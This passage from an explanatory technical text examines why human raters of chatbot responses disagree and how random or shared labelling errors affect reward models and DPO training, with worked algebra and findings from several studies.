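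Shen and colleagues reached a similar suspicion about HH-RLHF with a different method. They flipped a growing share of the labels in four datasets and found that the confidence of reward models trained on them fell. It fell sooner for HH-RLHF than for most of the other datasets, which they suggest may be because its labels were noisier to begin with. But HH-RLHF also contains many pairs of closely matched responses, which could have the same effect. Neither method measures how many of the dataset's raters were wrong.

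### Unclear prompts and different tastes

Whether disagreement counts as error depends partly on the question. Kraus and Kroll place labelling tasks on a scale. Counting how often the name "Susan" appears in a document has one right answer, so a rater who gives a different number is wrong. Deciding whether a sentence is sexist draws on raters' own experience and beliefs, so they should be expected to differ.

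Forcing agreement on tasks of the latter kind can make the labels worse. Kraus and Kroll retell a story about UCLA researchers who classified television programmes by how violent they were, using rules designed to make raters agree. The raters did agree, but they put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

Most requests to a chatbot lie between these extremes. Zhang and colleagues looked for the causes of disagreement in two datasets, MultiPref, which has about 10,000 pairs of responses, and HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000. They called a pair diverging if raters disagreed about which response was better and at least one of them had a strong preference. This was true of 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Raters strongly preferred opposite responses on 11% of all pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2.

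The researchers drew up a list of causes of disagreement from 100 diverging pairs in each dataset. Three researchers then classified 50 new pairs from each. A pair could have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt allows more than one reading | 20% | 22% |
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
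| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Level of complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals over what the model can do | 4% | 4% |
| One response complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both responses refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

One user asked the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. In one response, the model described itself as a robust, scalable server, and in the other it imitated the command prompt and waited for input. Both are reasonable readings of an unclear request. Another user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and received a 356-word answer and a 53-word one. Earlier work had found that raters favour long answers on average, but many individual raters evidently don't.

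Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences, not raters' mistakes. Their evidence makes this plausible but doesn't quite establish it. They inferred the causes by reading the responses rather than asking the raters. They also classified only diverging pairs. Two responses to the same prompt often differ in length, so to show that length drives disagreement, it would help to know how often lengths also differ in pairs on which everyone agreed. Their definition also excludes disagreements in which everyone's preference was slight, where raters are most likely to be guessing. The three researchers reached only moderate agreement on the causes, with kappas of 0.59 and 0.58, although they counted as agreeing only when they picked exactly the same set of causes.

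The experts' judgements of research reports support the idea that differences in taste explain some disagreement. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.50 on law and regulation and 0.48 on science and technology, but 0.37 on daily life and 0.35 on the arts. Carelessness alone would not obviously make agreement vary by subject in this way.

Measuring differences in taste takes many more labels than most projects collect. When two raters disagree, opinion might be evenly split, or one of them might hold a view that almost nobody else shares. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) describes a dataset with 25 labels for each of 500 pairs of responses to open-ended prompts, where several answers may be equally good. If 60% of people prefer one response, the share in a sample of 25 will typically be off by about ten percentage points. A sample of that size can distinguish a lopsided preference from an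 even split, but it can't show how many people would give the same answer if asked again.

### How the question is put

The crowd workers in *Safe RLHF* agreed 61.7% of the time when asked for one overall preference. Workers who judged helpfulness and safety separately agreed 69.0% and 66.5% of the time. If one response complies with a request for dangerous advice and another declines, two people may agree about which is more useful and which is safer but still disagree about which is better overall. Asking two questions spares raters from weighing usefulness against safety, but someone else then has to, and in *Safe RLHF* the developers set the balance during training.

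Raters can disagree because they interpret the same word differently. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" might mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third. Psychologists call it measurement non-invariance when the same question measures different things in different people. Repeating the question won't reveal the problem, because each rater may apply their own meaning consistently. Interviewing raters might reveal it, and so might testing whether particular questions work differently for different groups.

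Dsouza and Kovatchev had the same students rate the same material in two formats. In one, students scored each response alone from 1 to 5. In the other, they saw two responses side by side, chose one or neither, and, if they chose one, said whether it was a little or much better. They did the two tasks at different times, with the items reshuffled. The instructions left "quality" undefined to allow for personal interpretation.

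In Dsouza and Kovatchev's experiment, two students agreed on 54% of pairs when their separate scores were turned into preferences, with a weighted kappa of 0.38. With side-by-side choices they agreed on 59%, with a kappa of 0.40. This small difference gives little support to the many developers who prefer side-by-side choices because they expect them to be more reliable.

The labels changed more than these averages suggest. Students' side-by-side choices matched the preferences implied by their own separate scores only 60% of the time. At least on this strict measure, switching the format changed the labels about as much as switching the student did. If a tie counts as compatible with either choice, students matched themselves 88% of the time, so outright reversals were much less common than shifts to or from a tie.

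The formats also produced disagreement on different items. Dsouza and Kovatchev called an item ambiguous when two students' answers lay at least three points apart, and the overlap between the two sets of ambiguous items was only 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. They conclude that difficulty depends more on the task's design than on the individual item. That may be too strong, because with two students per item, even a divisive response will often go to two people who happen to agree. The overlap would probably also be low if they repeated the same format, which they didn't test.

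### Carelessness and changes of mind

Some disagreement is error, because raters get tired, misread instructions or click the wrong button. Kraus and Kroll recommend clear guidelines, practice rounds, short sessions and a small pilot to find out whether disagreements come from the task or from the raters. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* removed 151 of its 972 judgements, or about 16%, for incomplete response pairs, failed attention checks or other abnormal behaviour.

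Ten participants who had passed these checks repeated a total of 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same response 68.0% of the time. Where they had originally called one response "slightly better", they picked the same side in 17 of 29 cases (58.6%), which is compatible with guessing given so few cases. They repeated their choice in about 74% of the remaining comparisons. The researchers used only the "much better" labels when they tested their models.

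This result complicates the conclusion that disagreement mostly reflects taste. Two people with exactly the same preferences, each as changeable as these participants, would agree only 68% of the time, which is well within the range in the table. The study covered only ten people judging one unusual kind of response, so it doesn't show how common this is elsewhere. But when a dataset has only one label from each rater, there is no way to tell a lasting difference of opinion from judgments that vary from one occasion to the next.

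### Answers without a preference behind them

Ghafouri and colleagues think answers often change for a deeper reason than carelessness. They start with the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that people's answers to some political questions had little relation to those they had given months earlier. Many people seemed to have no opinion but answered anyway, giving what researchers call non-attitudes. Later work by Jon Krosnick, who studies survey methods, suggests that people do this to be cooperative or to avoid appearing ignorant, and that the pattern of answers shifts sharply when a survey offers "I don't know" as an option.

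Other people do have a preference to report, but they form it only when asked. The psychologist Paul Slovic called this the construction of preference. People may choose A over B when they see both, then give B the higher score when they rate each alone. They also respond differently to a 90% survival rate and a 10% death rate. The students whose scores and choices conflicted may also have been forming their preferences as they answered.

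Ghafouri and colleagues sort raters' answers into four types:

- A non-attitude has no preference behind it, and they would exclude it or give it less weight.
- A constructed preference carries weak information that depends on the context. They would ask the question more carefully and interpret the answer cautiously.
- A measurement artefact comes from a fault in the process, such as a rater misunderstanding the task. The remedy is to fix the task or screen the raters.
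- A genuine preference reflects the rater's values or tastes, though these may not yet be settled. It should be used for training, with methods that allow for disagreement.

They looked for these types in two datasets. In PRISM, people talked to language models and scored the replies. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful prompts were, from 0 to 100.

### The greeting rated 10, 50 and 100

Neither dataset was designed to test consistency, so Ghafouri and colleagues searched for similar items that the same person had rated. They converted each prompt into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and measured how close the embeddings of two prompts were. They counted a pair of ratings as inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. By this measure, 136 of 683 candidate pairs (20%) were inconsistent in PRISM, and 240 of 673 (36%) in PluriHarms.

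They also report that the typical PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56% of the similar pairs they had scored. This figure is hard to interpret because PRISM participants scored replies from several models to the same opening prompt, and giving different replies different scores isn't inconsistent. In a check in the paper's appendix covering far more pairs, the rate was almost the same, about 55%, whether the prompts were loosely related or identical. If the score differences came mainly from unstable judgement of the same material, closer matches should produce closer scores.

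Exact repeats provide the cleaner evidence. Of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs, 65 had identical prompts and replies, and in 44 of these the reply also came from the same model. The scores in these 44 cases differed by 35 points on average. In one, the user wrote "Hello" and the model replied "Hi there! How can I help you today?" The same person scored this exchange 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

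The researchers read all 44 cases and classified 25 as non-attitudes, including the greeting, and 14 as constructed preferences. In one of those 14, a rater gave scores of 87 and 54 to the same neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The reply could seem balanced or evasive, depending on what the rater had in mind. Four cases were measurement artefacts, such as a reply that repeated the user's prompt and received scores of 47 and 1. The last was a genuine but unsettled preference, in which a rater gave 63 and 85 to a reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person.

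These proportions describe 44 cases that Ghafouri and colleagues selected because the scores conflicted. The proportions don't measure how often people gave the same exchange the same score twice, and the researchers acknowledge that they cannot estimate how common non-attitudes are. They also relied on their own judgement of whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content. They classified all 18 cases of generic conversation as non-attitudes and regard this as support for their categories, but generic content was one of the features they used to recognise a non-attitude.

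The examples are an imperfect fit for the paper's larger argument. Ghafouri and colleagues are most worried about judgements involving values, yet only four of the 44 cases concerned values, and they classified none of those as non-attitudes. Someone who scores a greeting at random may still have firm views about racism or medical advice. The greeting scores may also have a more mundane explanation, such as carelessness or the rater comparing the reply with different alternatives each time.

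### Two wordings of the same request

Ghafouri and colleagues tested the effect of wording with seven pairs of prompts from PluriHarms. They judged three pairs to be the same request in different words. In the other four, they thought one prompt was clearly more harmful, for instance because it asked for a more graphic account of cruelty to an animal.

For the three pairs of equivalent prompts, the two ratings differed by no more than 15 points in 70.8% of cases, by 16 to 30 in 12.5%, and by more than 30 in 16.7%. One person rated one request for help defeating a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 and another 0. For the four unequal pairs, raters scored the less harmful prompt more than 15 points higher in 7.9% of cases. The researchers interpret large gaps between ratings of equivalent prompts as constructed preferences, and reversals on the unequal pairs as non-attitudes.

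The three equivalent pairs behaved quite differently:

| Pair of prompts | Ratings more than 30 points apart | Average for each wording |
|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 5.0% | 6.2 and 6.2 |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 22.2% | 48.2 and 49.3 |
| Reactor safety systems | 24.2% | 79.6 and 64.7 |

Individuals often gave the two security prompts very different scores, but the differences nearly cancelled out across the group, so for training purposes they resemble random error. The reactor wording shifted the whole group's scores by about 15 points, and adding more raters would not correct that. The shift could be a shared bias caused by alarming words, or the raters may have seen a difference that the researchers didn't. One researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and three pairs are few to generalise from. A follow-up survey had only 15 participants, about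 13% of whom gave equivalent prompts scores at least 15 points apart.

### What happens when inconsistent raters are removed

When Ghafouri and colleagues removed highly inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of raters also gave harm scores about 13 points higher than the less consistent half. Because inconsistency goes with more permissive judgements, the researchers conclude that it isn't harmless scatter around a common average.

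For this analysis, the researchers measure inconsistency by grouping prompts into themes, such as child harm or privacy, instead of comparing ratings of matching prompts. They divide the variation in a rater's scores within each theme by the variation they would expect from random groups of the same rater's scores. A ratio near 1 means the rater's scores within a theme vary about as much as a random selection.

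But a theme can contain both mild and appalling requests, and a careful rater should score them differently. Someone who gives every prompt about child harm 100 will look consistent on this measure, while someone who distinguishes a worried parent's question from a predator's may not. This could partly explain the strong negative correlation (−0.65) between raters' inconsistency and their average harm score. Removing the "inconsistent" raters might then remove people who make finer distinctions or hold more permissive views.

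The size of the effect is also uncertain. In the appendix simulation, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and took the majority verdict. Compared with drawing from everyone, the verdict changed for 17 prompts when they drew only from the more consistent half, and for 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half. They don't explain how these counts produce 18.6%. They also don't report how many verdicts would change with a random half of the raters. That comparison would be useful because small panels sometimes change their verdict on close cases anyway.

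Most raters' scores were less scattered than the random baseline, so the ratings contained a good deal of structure. Age, education, politics and other traits explained almost none of the differences in how inconsistent raters were, which means a developer couldn't easily screen for inconsistency in advance. Ghafouri and colleagues didn't train a reward model, and they say it remains an open question whether filtering raters would improve one.

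### Inattention and better noise models

Ghafouri and colleagues report that inconsistencies remain among raters who pass attention checks and judge clear cases reliably, and that they vary with the wording and type of content. This makes it unlikely that inattention alone explains them. Some raters may still concentrate on difficult questions and stop caring when asked to score a greeting, which would also make inconsistency vary with content.

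A more technical objection is that existing methods can already handle such behaviour. A developer can extend the Bradley-Terry model so that each rater has their own reliability and each item its own difficulty. If a person would choose A in 75% of contexts, the model can treat this as a weak preference for A. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that this is often the right way to treat a constructed preference. They object to treating every unstable answer this way, because some answers reflect no preference at all, and answers that follow the wording or order of the options would teach the model something it shouldn't learn. They add that ordinary noise models are worst at handling inconsistency that leans in one direction, though this part of their reply depends on the disputed link between inconsistency and permissive ratings.

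The distinction matters less for random answers, because a noise model discounts them even without a separate category for them. It matters more when something in the question leads people without a preference to the same answer, because a model trained only on their labels can't distinguish that influence from something they value.

To find out why raters disagree, Ghafouri and colleagues suggest showing them a few items twice, preferably in different sessions. This would not be very expensive. In their example, five raters label 2,000 items each at 50 cents a label, for $5,000 in total. Repeating 5% of the items costs another $250 and gives each rater 100 items to judge again. If two raters disagree and both repeat their answers, they probably have different preferences or understand the question differently. If their answers keep changing, the label deserves less confidence. The test does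 not detect errors that a rater makes both times, such as being misled by the same confident tone.

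## What random labelling errors do to the trained model

Developers usually train on mistaken labels along with the rest. If the mistakes are random, a little algebra shows what they do.

### How flipped labels weaken a preference

Suppose a share $p$ of people prefer response A to response B, and chance then reverses a share $e$ of the labels. Labels for A come from people who prefer A and recorded it correctly, and from people who prefer B and recorded it wrongly. The share of labels for A is therefore

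$$\tilde{p} = (1-e)\,p + e\,(1-p) = e + (1-2e)\,p$$

Subtracting one half from both sides gives $\tilde{p} - \tfrac12 = (1-2e)\,(p - \tfrac12)$. Random errors scale every preference's distance from an even split by the same factor. While $e$ is below one half, the response that most people prefer still gets most of the labels. At one half the labels carry no information, and above one half the less preferred response gets most of them.

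The earlier estimate of a 24.5% error rate for Anthropic's labels treated all disagreement as error. At that rate, a preference that 90% of people share appears in the data as about 70%, since $0.245 + 0.51 \times 0.90 = 0.704$. The gap between the two responses' Bradley-Terry scores shrinks from 2.20 to 0.87.

DPO also shows this shrinkage. *ROPO* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proves that the model with the lowest DPO loss on flipped labels predicts $\tilde{p}$ instead of $p$. That model still ranks the responses correctly but shifts less towards the better one. In an earlier example, a 70% majority and a weak penalty ($\beta = 0.1$) led to a policy that favoured the popular response by about 4,800 to 1. With 24.5% of labels flipped, the majority looks like about 60% and the ratio falls to about 63 to 1. Random errors therefore act rather like a stronger penalty for leaving the reference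 model. This is not clearly a loss, because 30% of people preferred the other response.

The larger effect of random errors is to increase the number of labels needed. With $n$ labels on a close question, chance typically moves the observed share by about $0.5/\sqrt{n}$. If a fraction $e$ of labels are flipped, the majority's lead shrinks to $1-2e$ of its true size, so detecting it as clearly takes about $1/(1-2e)^2$ times as many labels. At an error rate of 24.5%, that is about 3.8 times as many. A 60% majority is two standard errors above an even split after about 100 error-free labels, or about 380 labels with these errors. The multiple is larger for lopsided preferences, but those need few labels anyway.

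*Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) derives the same rule for a whole policy. It proves that, for a simplified class of policies and a loss that corrects for flipped labels, the error in the learned policy is at most proportional to $\frac{1}{1-2e}\sqrt{d/n}$, where $d$ is the number of parameters. As $e$ rises, $n$ must grow as $1/(1-2e)^2$ to keep that bound fixed.

| Share of labels flipped | A 90% preference appears as | Labels needed, compared with no errors |
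|---|---|---|
| 10% | 82% | 1.6 times |
| 20% | 74% | 2.8 times |
| 24.5% | 70% | 3.8 times |
| 30% | 66% | 6.3 times |
| 40% | 58% | 25 times |
| 45% | 54% | 100 times |

### Asking several raters about the same pair

A developer can also reduce random error by collecting several labels for each pair and keeping the majority verdict. If each rater is right with probability $a = 0.755$ and their errors are independent, a majority of three is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

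$$a^3 + 3a^2(1-a) = 0.430 + 0.419 \approx 0.85$$

For five raters the same reasoning gives about 0.90.

Taking the majority of three votes cuts the error rate from 24.5% to 15%. By the rule above, a pair labelled this way is worth about 1.9 pairs labelled once, but its labels cost three times as much. If new pairs cost little, the model learns more from three different pairs labelled once each. This is a reasonable defence of Ouyang and colleagues' decision to label most comparisons only once.

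The calculation also assumes that all pairs are equally hard. In the other case considered earlier, where all raters get the same 26% of pairs right and guess on the rest, a majority of three would be right 63% of the time, as often as one rater, because a majority vote among random guesses is right only half the time.

### An experiment with a known noise rate

Nobody knows the true error rate of a real preference dataset. In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) therefore trained an 11-billion-parameter reward model on human preference pairs and treated its rankings as correct, so that they could count errors against them.

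The policy was a much smaller model, with 770 million parameters. It generated eight responses to each prompt, and the researchers grouped these into four pairs. The reward model chose the better response in each pair. The researchers then corrupted some of those choices and trained the policy on the result with DPO. They did this for Reddit summaries and for Anthropic's helpfulness conversations, at noise rates from 5% to 50%, and repeated each run five to ten times. The win rate was the share of test prompts on which the large reward model scored the policy's response after DPO above its response before DPO.

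They corrupted the choices in three ways:

- Random noise reverses every choice with the same probability, like a slip of the finger.
- Stochastic noise applies the Bradley-Terry formula to the two scores, so errors are common when the responses are close in quality and rare when they are far apart.
- Gaussian noise adds a random amount to each response's score and then picks the higher one, which imitates a reward model that has learned people's preferences imperfectly.

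At the same noise rate, all three kinds of noise did similar damage. Below 30% noise, raising the rate by ten percentage points lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. At 45% noise, the trained policy still beat the policy it started from more than half the time, but at 50% it lost more often than it won.

This shape is roughly what the algebra predicts. Going from 10% to 20% noise raises the number of labels needed by less than a factor of two, while going from 40% to 45% raises it by a factor of four. Training probably still helped at 45% because the dataset was large. If each of the roughly 93,000 Reddit training entries supplied four pairs, the labels were equivalent to about 3,700 clean ones. The harm at 50% also makes sense, because DPO changes the policy to fit the labels even when they contain nothing to learn,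 and a random change to a working model usually makes it worse.

Later papers often quote the steepest part of the curve. Liang and colleagues, for example, write that a 10% increase in noise may lower DPO's win rate by 30%, but omit that this drop occurred only above 40% noise. Gao and colleagues put the noise in typical preference data at 20% to 40%, and over much of that range the win rate falls far more slowly.

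The 11-billion-parameter model that Gao and colleagues used as the standard had itself learned from human labels, so a noise rate of 0% means complete agreement with that model, not freedom from human error. If the model had learned to favour long summaries, a policy that wrote longer summaries would win, and the experiment would count this as success. The model's judgements were also perfectly repeatable, unlike people's. The experiment therefore measured how well DPO recovers a consistent standard from noisy labels, but it could not test whether the standard was a good one.

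They also tried some common remedies. A stronger penalty for diverging from the reference model did not help in general and sometimes hurt, and more dropout, which randomly disables parts of the network during training, hurt significantly. Keeping only pairs whose reward model scores were far apart helped consistently against stochastic and Gaussian noise, even though it discarded more than half of the data. It did not help against random noise, which affects easy pairs as often as hard ones. The filter used the same 11-billion-parameter model that defined the right answers, which developers with real data cannot do.

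### Flipped labels in larger models

Newer experiments train larger models on public datasets after randomly flipping some of the labels. Liang and colleagues used two 7-billion-parameter models. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used the 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2. The table gives win rates after ordinary DPO.

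| Source | Model | Dataset | No added flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | Mistral-7B | UltraFeedback | 90.6% | 86.2% | 82.7% |
| Liang and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | UltraFeedback | 60.5% | 56.2% | 54.0% |
| Liang and colleagues | Mistral-7B | Reddit summaries | 63.0% | 56.8% | 49.6% |
| Liang and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | Reddit summaries | 56.8% | 42.4% | 35.2% |
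| Nishimori and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B | HH-RLHF | 84.5% | 81.8% | 79.6% |
| Nishimori and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B | UltraFeedback | 60.3% | 58.3% | 55.5% |

Only figures in the same row are fully comparable, because the opponents and AI judges differed between rows. Reversing two labels in five lowered performance by between 5 and 8 points in conversation and instruction following, and by 13 and 22 points in summarisation. Liang and colleagues suggest that summarisation is affected more because it is a more objective task.

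The datasets presumably contained errors before anyone added more. Flipping a fraction $p$ of the labels at random shrinks the preference signal by a factor of $1 - 2p$, and the factors for two independent rounds multiply. If 24.5% of the HH-RLHF labels were already wrong, flipping another 40% would therefore leave about 45% wrong in total ($0.51 \times 0.20 \approx 0.10$). The 79.6% win rate after training on such labels was measured against fixed reference responses, so much of it may reflect what the model could do before it saw any preference labels.

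The claim that random errors average out also depends on how long training lasts. The algebra describes a model that learns the overall share of labels on each side, but a large network can memorise individual labels if it is trained on them repeatedly. With 20% of labels flipped, Mistral's win rate on summaries fell from 56.8% after one pass through the data to 48.6% after three. DPO is vulnerable to this because, as described earlier, the labels that are least likely under the policy have the largest effect on its updates, and many of those labels will be wrong.

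Weakening the penalty $\beta$ should partly compensate for flips, because flips shrink the gaps between responses. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* with GPT-2-large, an older and smaller model, on film reviews. With 40% of labels flipped, a lower $\beta$ did not restore the model to the level it reached on clean labels. A weaker penalty can increase the effect of what the policy has learned, but it can't recover the information that the flips destroyed.

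### Correcting the loss for a known error rate

If a developer knows the error rate, the loss itself can allow for it. The corrected loss that Chowdhury and colleagues call robust DPO is

$$\hat{L} = \frac{(1-e)\,L(\text{recorded label}) - e\,L(\text{opposite label})}{1-2e}$$

where $L$ is the ordinary DPO loss for one pair. The formula charges the policy for contradicting the recorded label and gives it a partial refund in case the label is wrong.

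In the wool-jumper example, with response A given a 69% chance of winning, the ordinary loss was 0.37 for a label of A and 1.17 for a label of B. With $e = 0.245$, the corrected loss for a label of A is

$$\frac{0.755 \times 0.37 - 0.245 \times 1.17}{0.51} \approx -0.01$$

and for a label of B it is about 1.56. Now suppose the rater prefers A. The recorded label will be A 75.5% of the time and B 24.5% of the time, so the average corrected loss is $0.755 \times (-0.01) + 0.245 \times 1.56$, or about 0.37. That is the ordinary loss for the correct label. Averaged over many pairs, the policy receives the same training signal as it would from clean data.

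The correction makes each update larger. In ordinary DPO, a label of A pushes the policy towards A with a weight of 0.31, and a label of B pushes it towards B with a weight of 0.69. The correction adds $e/(1-2e)$ to both weights, which is 0.48 here and 4.5 at 45% noise. The updates from right and wrong labels average to the correct update, but because each is larger, the policy fluctuates more during training. Robust DPO restores the true size of the gaps but doesn't reduce the number of labels needed to find them.

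An older alternative, conservative DPO, weights the two losses by $1-e$ and $e$ and adds them, instead of subtracting one from the other. This discourages the policy from giving any label a probability close to 1, but it leaves the gaps between preferred and rejected responses too small.

In their own experiments on film reviews and Anthropic's data, Chowdhury and colleagues found that robust DPO withstood added noise better than plain or conservative DPO. Later comparisons are less favourable. Nishimori and colleagues set $e$ to the exact share of labels they had flipped. With 40% flipped, robust DPO scored 79.7% on HH-RLHF against 79.6% for plain DPO, and 55.2% on UltraFeedback against 55.5%. Liang and colleagues found a clear gain on Reddit summaries with 40% flipped (46.0% against 35.2% for Llama-2-7B) but little elsewhere. They point out that the method fully tolerates noise only when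 $e$ is exactly right. Even Nishimori and colleagues' value was probably too low, since it left out errors already in the data.

### When errors cluster on hard pairs

Raters are more likely to mislabel some pairs than others, so the formula for $\tilde{p}$ applies to each pair with its own error rate. If raters get 5% of easy pairs and 40% of hard pairs wrong, the better response still gets most of the labels in both groups, but the model learns much less from the hard pairs. If raters get most labels wrong on some type of pair, the model learns the wrong order for that type, even if the average error rate is low.

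This helps explain why a second set of experiments found much worse damage than Gao and colleagues did. In all of Gao's conditions below 50% noise, the better response was still more likely than not to win each pair. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) instead simulated errors by giving each pair a flip probability based on features such as its length, and reversing the label whenever that probability passed 0.8. Almost every label on a certain type of pair was therefore wrong, so the errors acted as a shared bias. Reversing 10% of the labels in HH Golden, a version of Anthropic's data with a wide gap between good and bad responses, cut the win rate of a 1-billion-parameter model after DPO from 87% to 34%. On UltraFeedback, the win rate fell only from 67% to 60%.

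Xu and colleagues propose to estimate the error rate of each pair during training. Their flipping-aware loss for pair $i$ is

$$L_i = -\log\big[(1-e_i)\,q_i + e_i\,(1-q_i)\big]$$

where $q_i$ is the probability that the policy gives to the recorded label and $e_i$ is the estimated chance that the label is wrong. A small second model predicts $e_i$ from the lengths of the responses, how surprising the policy finds their wording, and how far apart it scores them. Training alternates between the two models.

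The loss adjusts each label's weight according to its estimated error rate. If the policy gives the recorded label a 69% chance, a pair with an estimated error rate of 5% keeps about 93% of its usual weight, and one with a rate of 40% keeps about 26%. When the estimate exceeds 50%, the weight becomes negative and the policy learns the opposite of what the rater recorded.

With 40% of the labels in UltraFeedback reversed, Xu and colleagues' method raised the win rate of Llama-3.1-8B from 56.1% with plain DPO to 68.5%, and that of Mistral-7B from about 35% to 59%. The test favoured the method, however, because they generated the errors from the same kind of features that their second model uses to detect them. With no added errors, the smallest model's win rate was 66.9% on UltraFeedback, compared with 67.0% for plain DPO, and 88.7% on HH Golden, compared with 87.0%. A more serious problem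 is that the loss also treats real differences of taste as errors.

Wu and colleagues weight each pair in their loss in proportion to $q_i^{1/\beta'}$ instead of estimating error rates. Here $q_i$ is the probability the policy assigns to the label, and $\beta'$ is a setting the developer chooses. With $\beta' = 1$, a label with 90% probability counts nine times as much as one with 10%, on top of the usual DPO weighting. With $\beta' = 0.5$, it counts 81 times as much. DPO normally learns most from surprising labels, and this weighting reverses that, at the risk of ignoring surprising labels that are correct.

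### Losses that do not need the error rate

Another approach is to choose a loss on which random flips have no effect in the long run. A loss $\ell(z)$, where $z$ is the score gap in favour of the recorded label, is symmetric if $\ell(z) + \ell(-z)$ always equals the same constant $K$. A simple example is the probability that the model gives to the opposite label. In the jumper example this is 0.31 for a label of A and 0.69 for a label of B, which add up to 1. If a share $e$ of labels is wrong, the average loss is

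$$(1-e)\,\ell(z) + e\,\ell(-z) = (1-2e)\,\ell(z) + eK$$

Random label flips multiply the clean loss by a positive number and add a constant. Neither changes which model has the lowest loss, so the developer does not need to know the flip rate $e$.

The same algebra applies to each pair separately when error rates vary. Each pair keeps its correct order if its error rate is below one half, but pairs with many errors count for less, so a model that can't order every pair correctly will tend to get those pairs wrong. Nishimori and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee assumes errors are unrelated to the item, and that real raters are more likely to err when two responses are similar.

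They first tested the idea on pairs of handwritten digits, where the larger digit should usually win. With 30% of labels flipped, a reward model trained with the ordinary loss identified the larger digit 66% of the time, and one trained with the symmetric loss did so 81% of the time. The advantage was smaller in language models. With 40% of labels flipped, the symmetric loss reached 82.1% on HH-RLHF and 60.7% on UltraFeedback, 2.5 and 5.2 points above plain DPO. About half of that advantage was present without added flips, perhaps because the original labels contained errors or because the loss works better for other reasons.

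Liang and colleagues combine a symmetric loss with ordinary DPO, filter out the labels with the highest loss, and generate replacement pairs. Their full method beat DPO by 16 points on Mistral's summaries before they added any noise, which they take as a sign of how much noise the data already contained. The replacement pairs could account for some of that gain. A cleaner test on UltraFeedback used the symmetric loss alone. Flipping 40% of the labels lowered Mistral's score by 2.9 points with the symmetric loss and by 7.9 with plain DPO, though the symmetric loss started 1.4 points lower.

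Symmetric losses achieve this tolerance by discarding the size of the majority. Liang and colleagues prove that the best model under such a loss gives the more popular response a 100% chance of winning, whether 51% or 99% of people prefer it. Nishimori and colleagues show that ranking responses correctly is enough to improve on the reference model, but their proof assumes that each response has one true reward. When people's preferences differ, a symmetric loss treats the minority's labels exactly as it treats accidental errors. Liang and colleagues keep some of the ordinary DPO loss partly because its less extreme probabilities may avoid discriminating against minorities.

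### A more accurate reward model and a better policy

All these methods aim to recover the ranking that clean labels would have given. Researchers usually check a reward model by its accuracy, the share of unseen pairs that it ranks correctly, but a policy trained on the reward model does not necessarily improve as that accuracy rises.

Pan and colleagues found that reward models and the policies trained with them improved together, but unevenly. They added labelling errors that varied by item to the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset and trained reward models on it. Their noise-resistant method cut the mean squared error of the reward models' scores by more than a third, from 0.089 to 0.057. When they used the reward models to train policies, an AI judge's safety scores rose on all three benchmarks, though mostly by small amounts. For Qwen2.5-7B, the scores rose from 0.727 to 0.745, from 0.658 to 0.684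 and from 0.217 to 0.268.

Xu and colleagues found a sharper separation between ranking accuracy and win rate. They measured how well each trained policy ranked unseen pairs, using the reward implicit in DPO, and how often its own responses won. With 10% of HH Golden's labels reversed, plain DPO and Liang's loss ranked 93.5% and 93.3% of pairs correctly, yet their win rates were 34% and 81%. On UltraFeedback, reversing 40% of the labels reduced DPO's accuracy from 68% to 52%, barely better than guessing, while its win rate fell only from 67% to 64%. The accuracy figures are based on the policy's implicit reward, so they are only indirect evidence about separate reward models.

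In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, Chen and colleagues (2024) used separate reward models of varying accuracy to train language models to answer questions. The language models trained with moderately accurate reward models did better than those trained with the most accurate ones.

One reason is that accuracy depends only on the order of the scores. Dividing every score by ten leaves accuracy unchanged, but under the exact solution given earlier it has the same effect as making the penalty ten times stronger. Random flips do something similar when they shrink the gaps without changing the order. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin et al., 2025) proves more generally that when a reward model's scores for the policy's own responses vary little, the training objective is almost flat and the policy learns very slowly, even if the reward model ranks every pair perfectly. A less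 accurate reward model that spreads the scores further apart can therefore produce a better policy in the same training time. The variance also depends on which responses the policy tends to write, so a reward model that trains one policy well may train another poorly.

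## What errors that raters share do to the trained model

A majority vote makes labels more reliable only if each rater is right more often than not. Suppose raters favour long answers, so that they pick the better of two answers only 40% of the time when it is the shorter one. A majority of five picks it when at least three of them do:

$$10\,(0.4)^3(0.6)^2 + 5\,(0.4)^4(0.6) + (0.4)^5 \approx 0.32$$

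The majority vote is right less often than a single rater. With 25 raters it would be right about 15% of the time, and with 101 raters about 2%.

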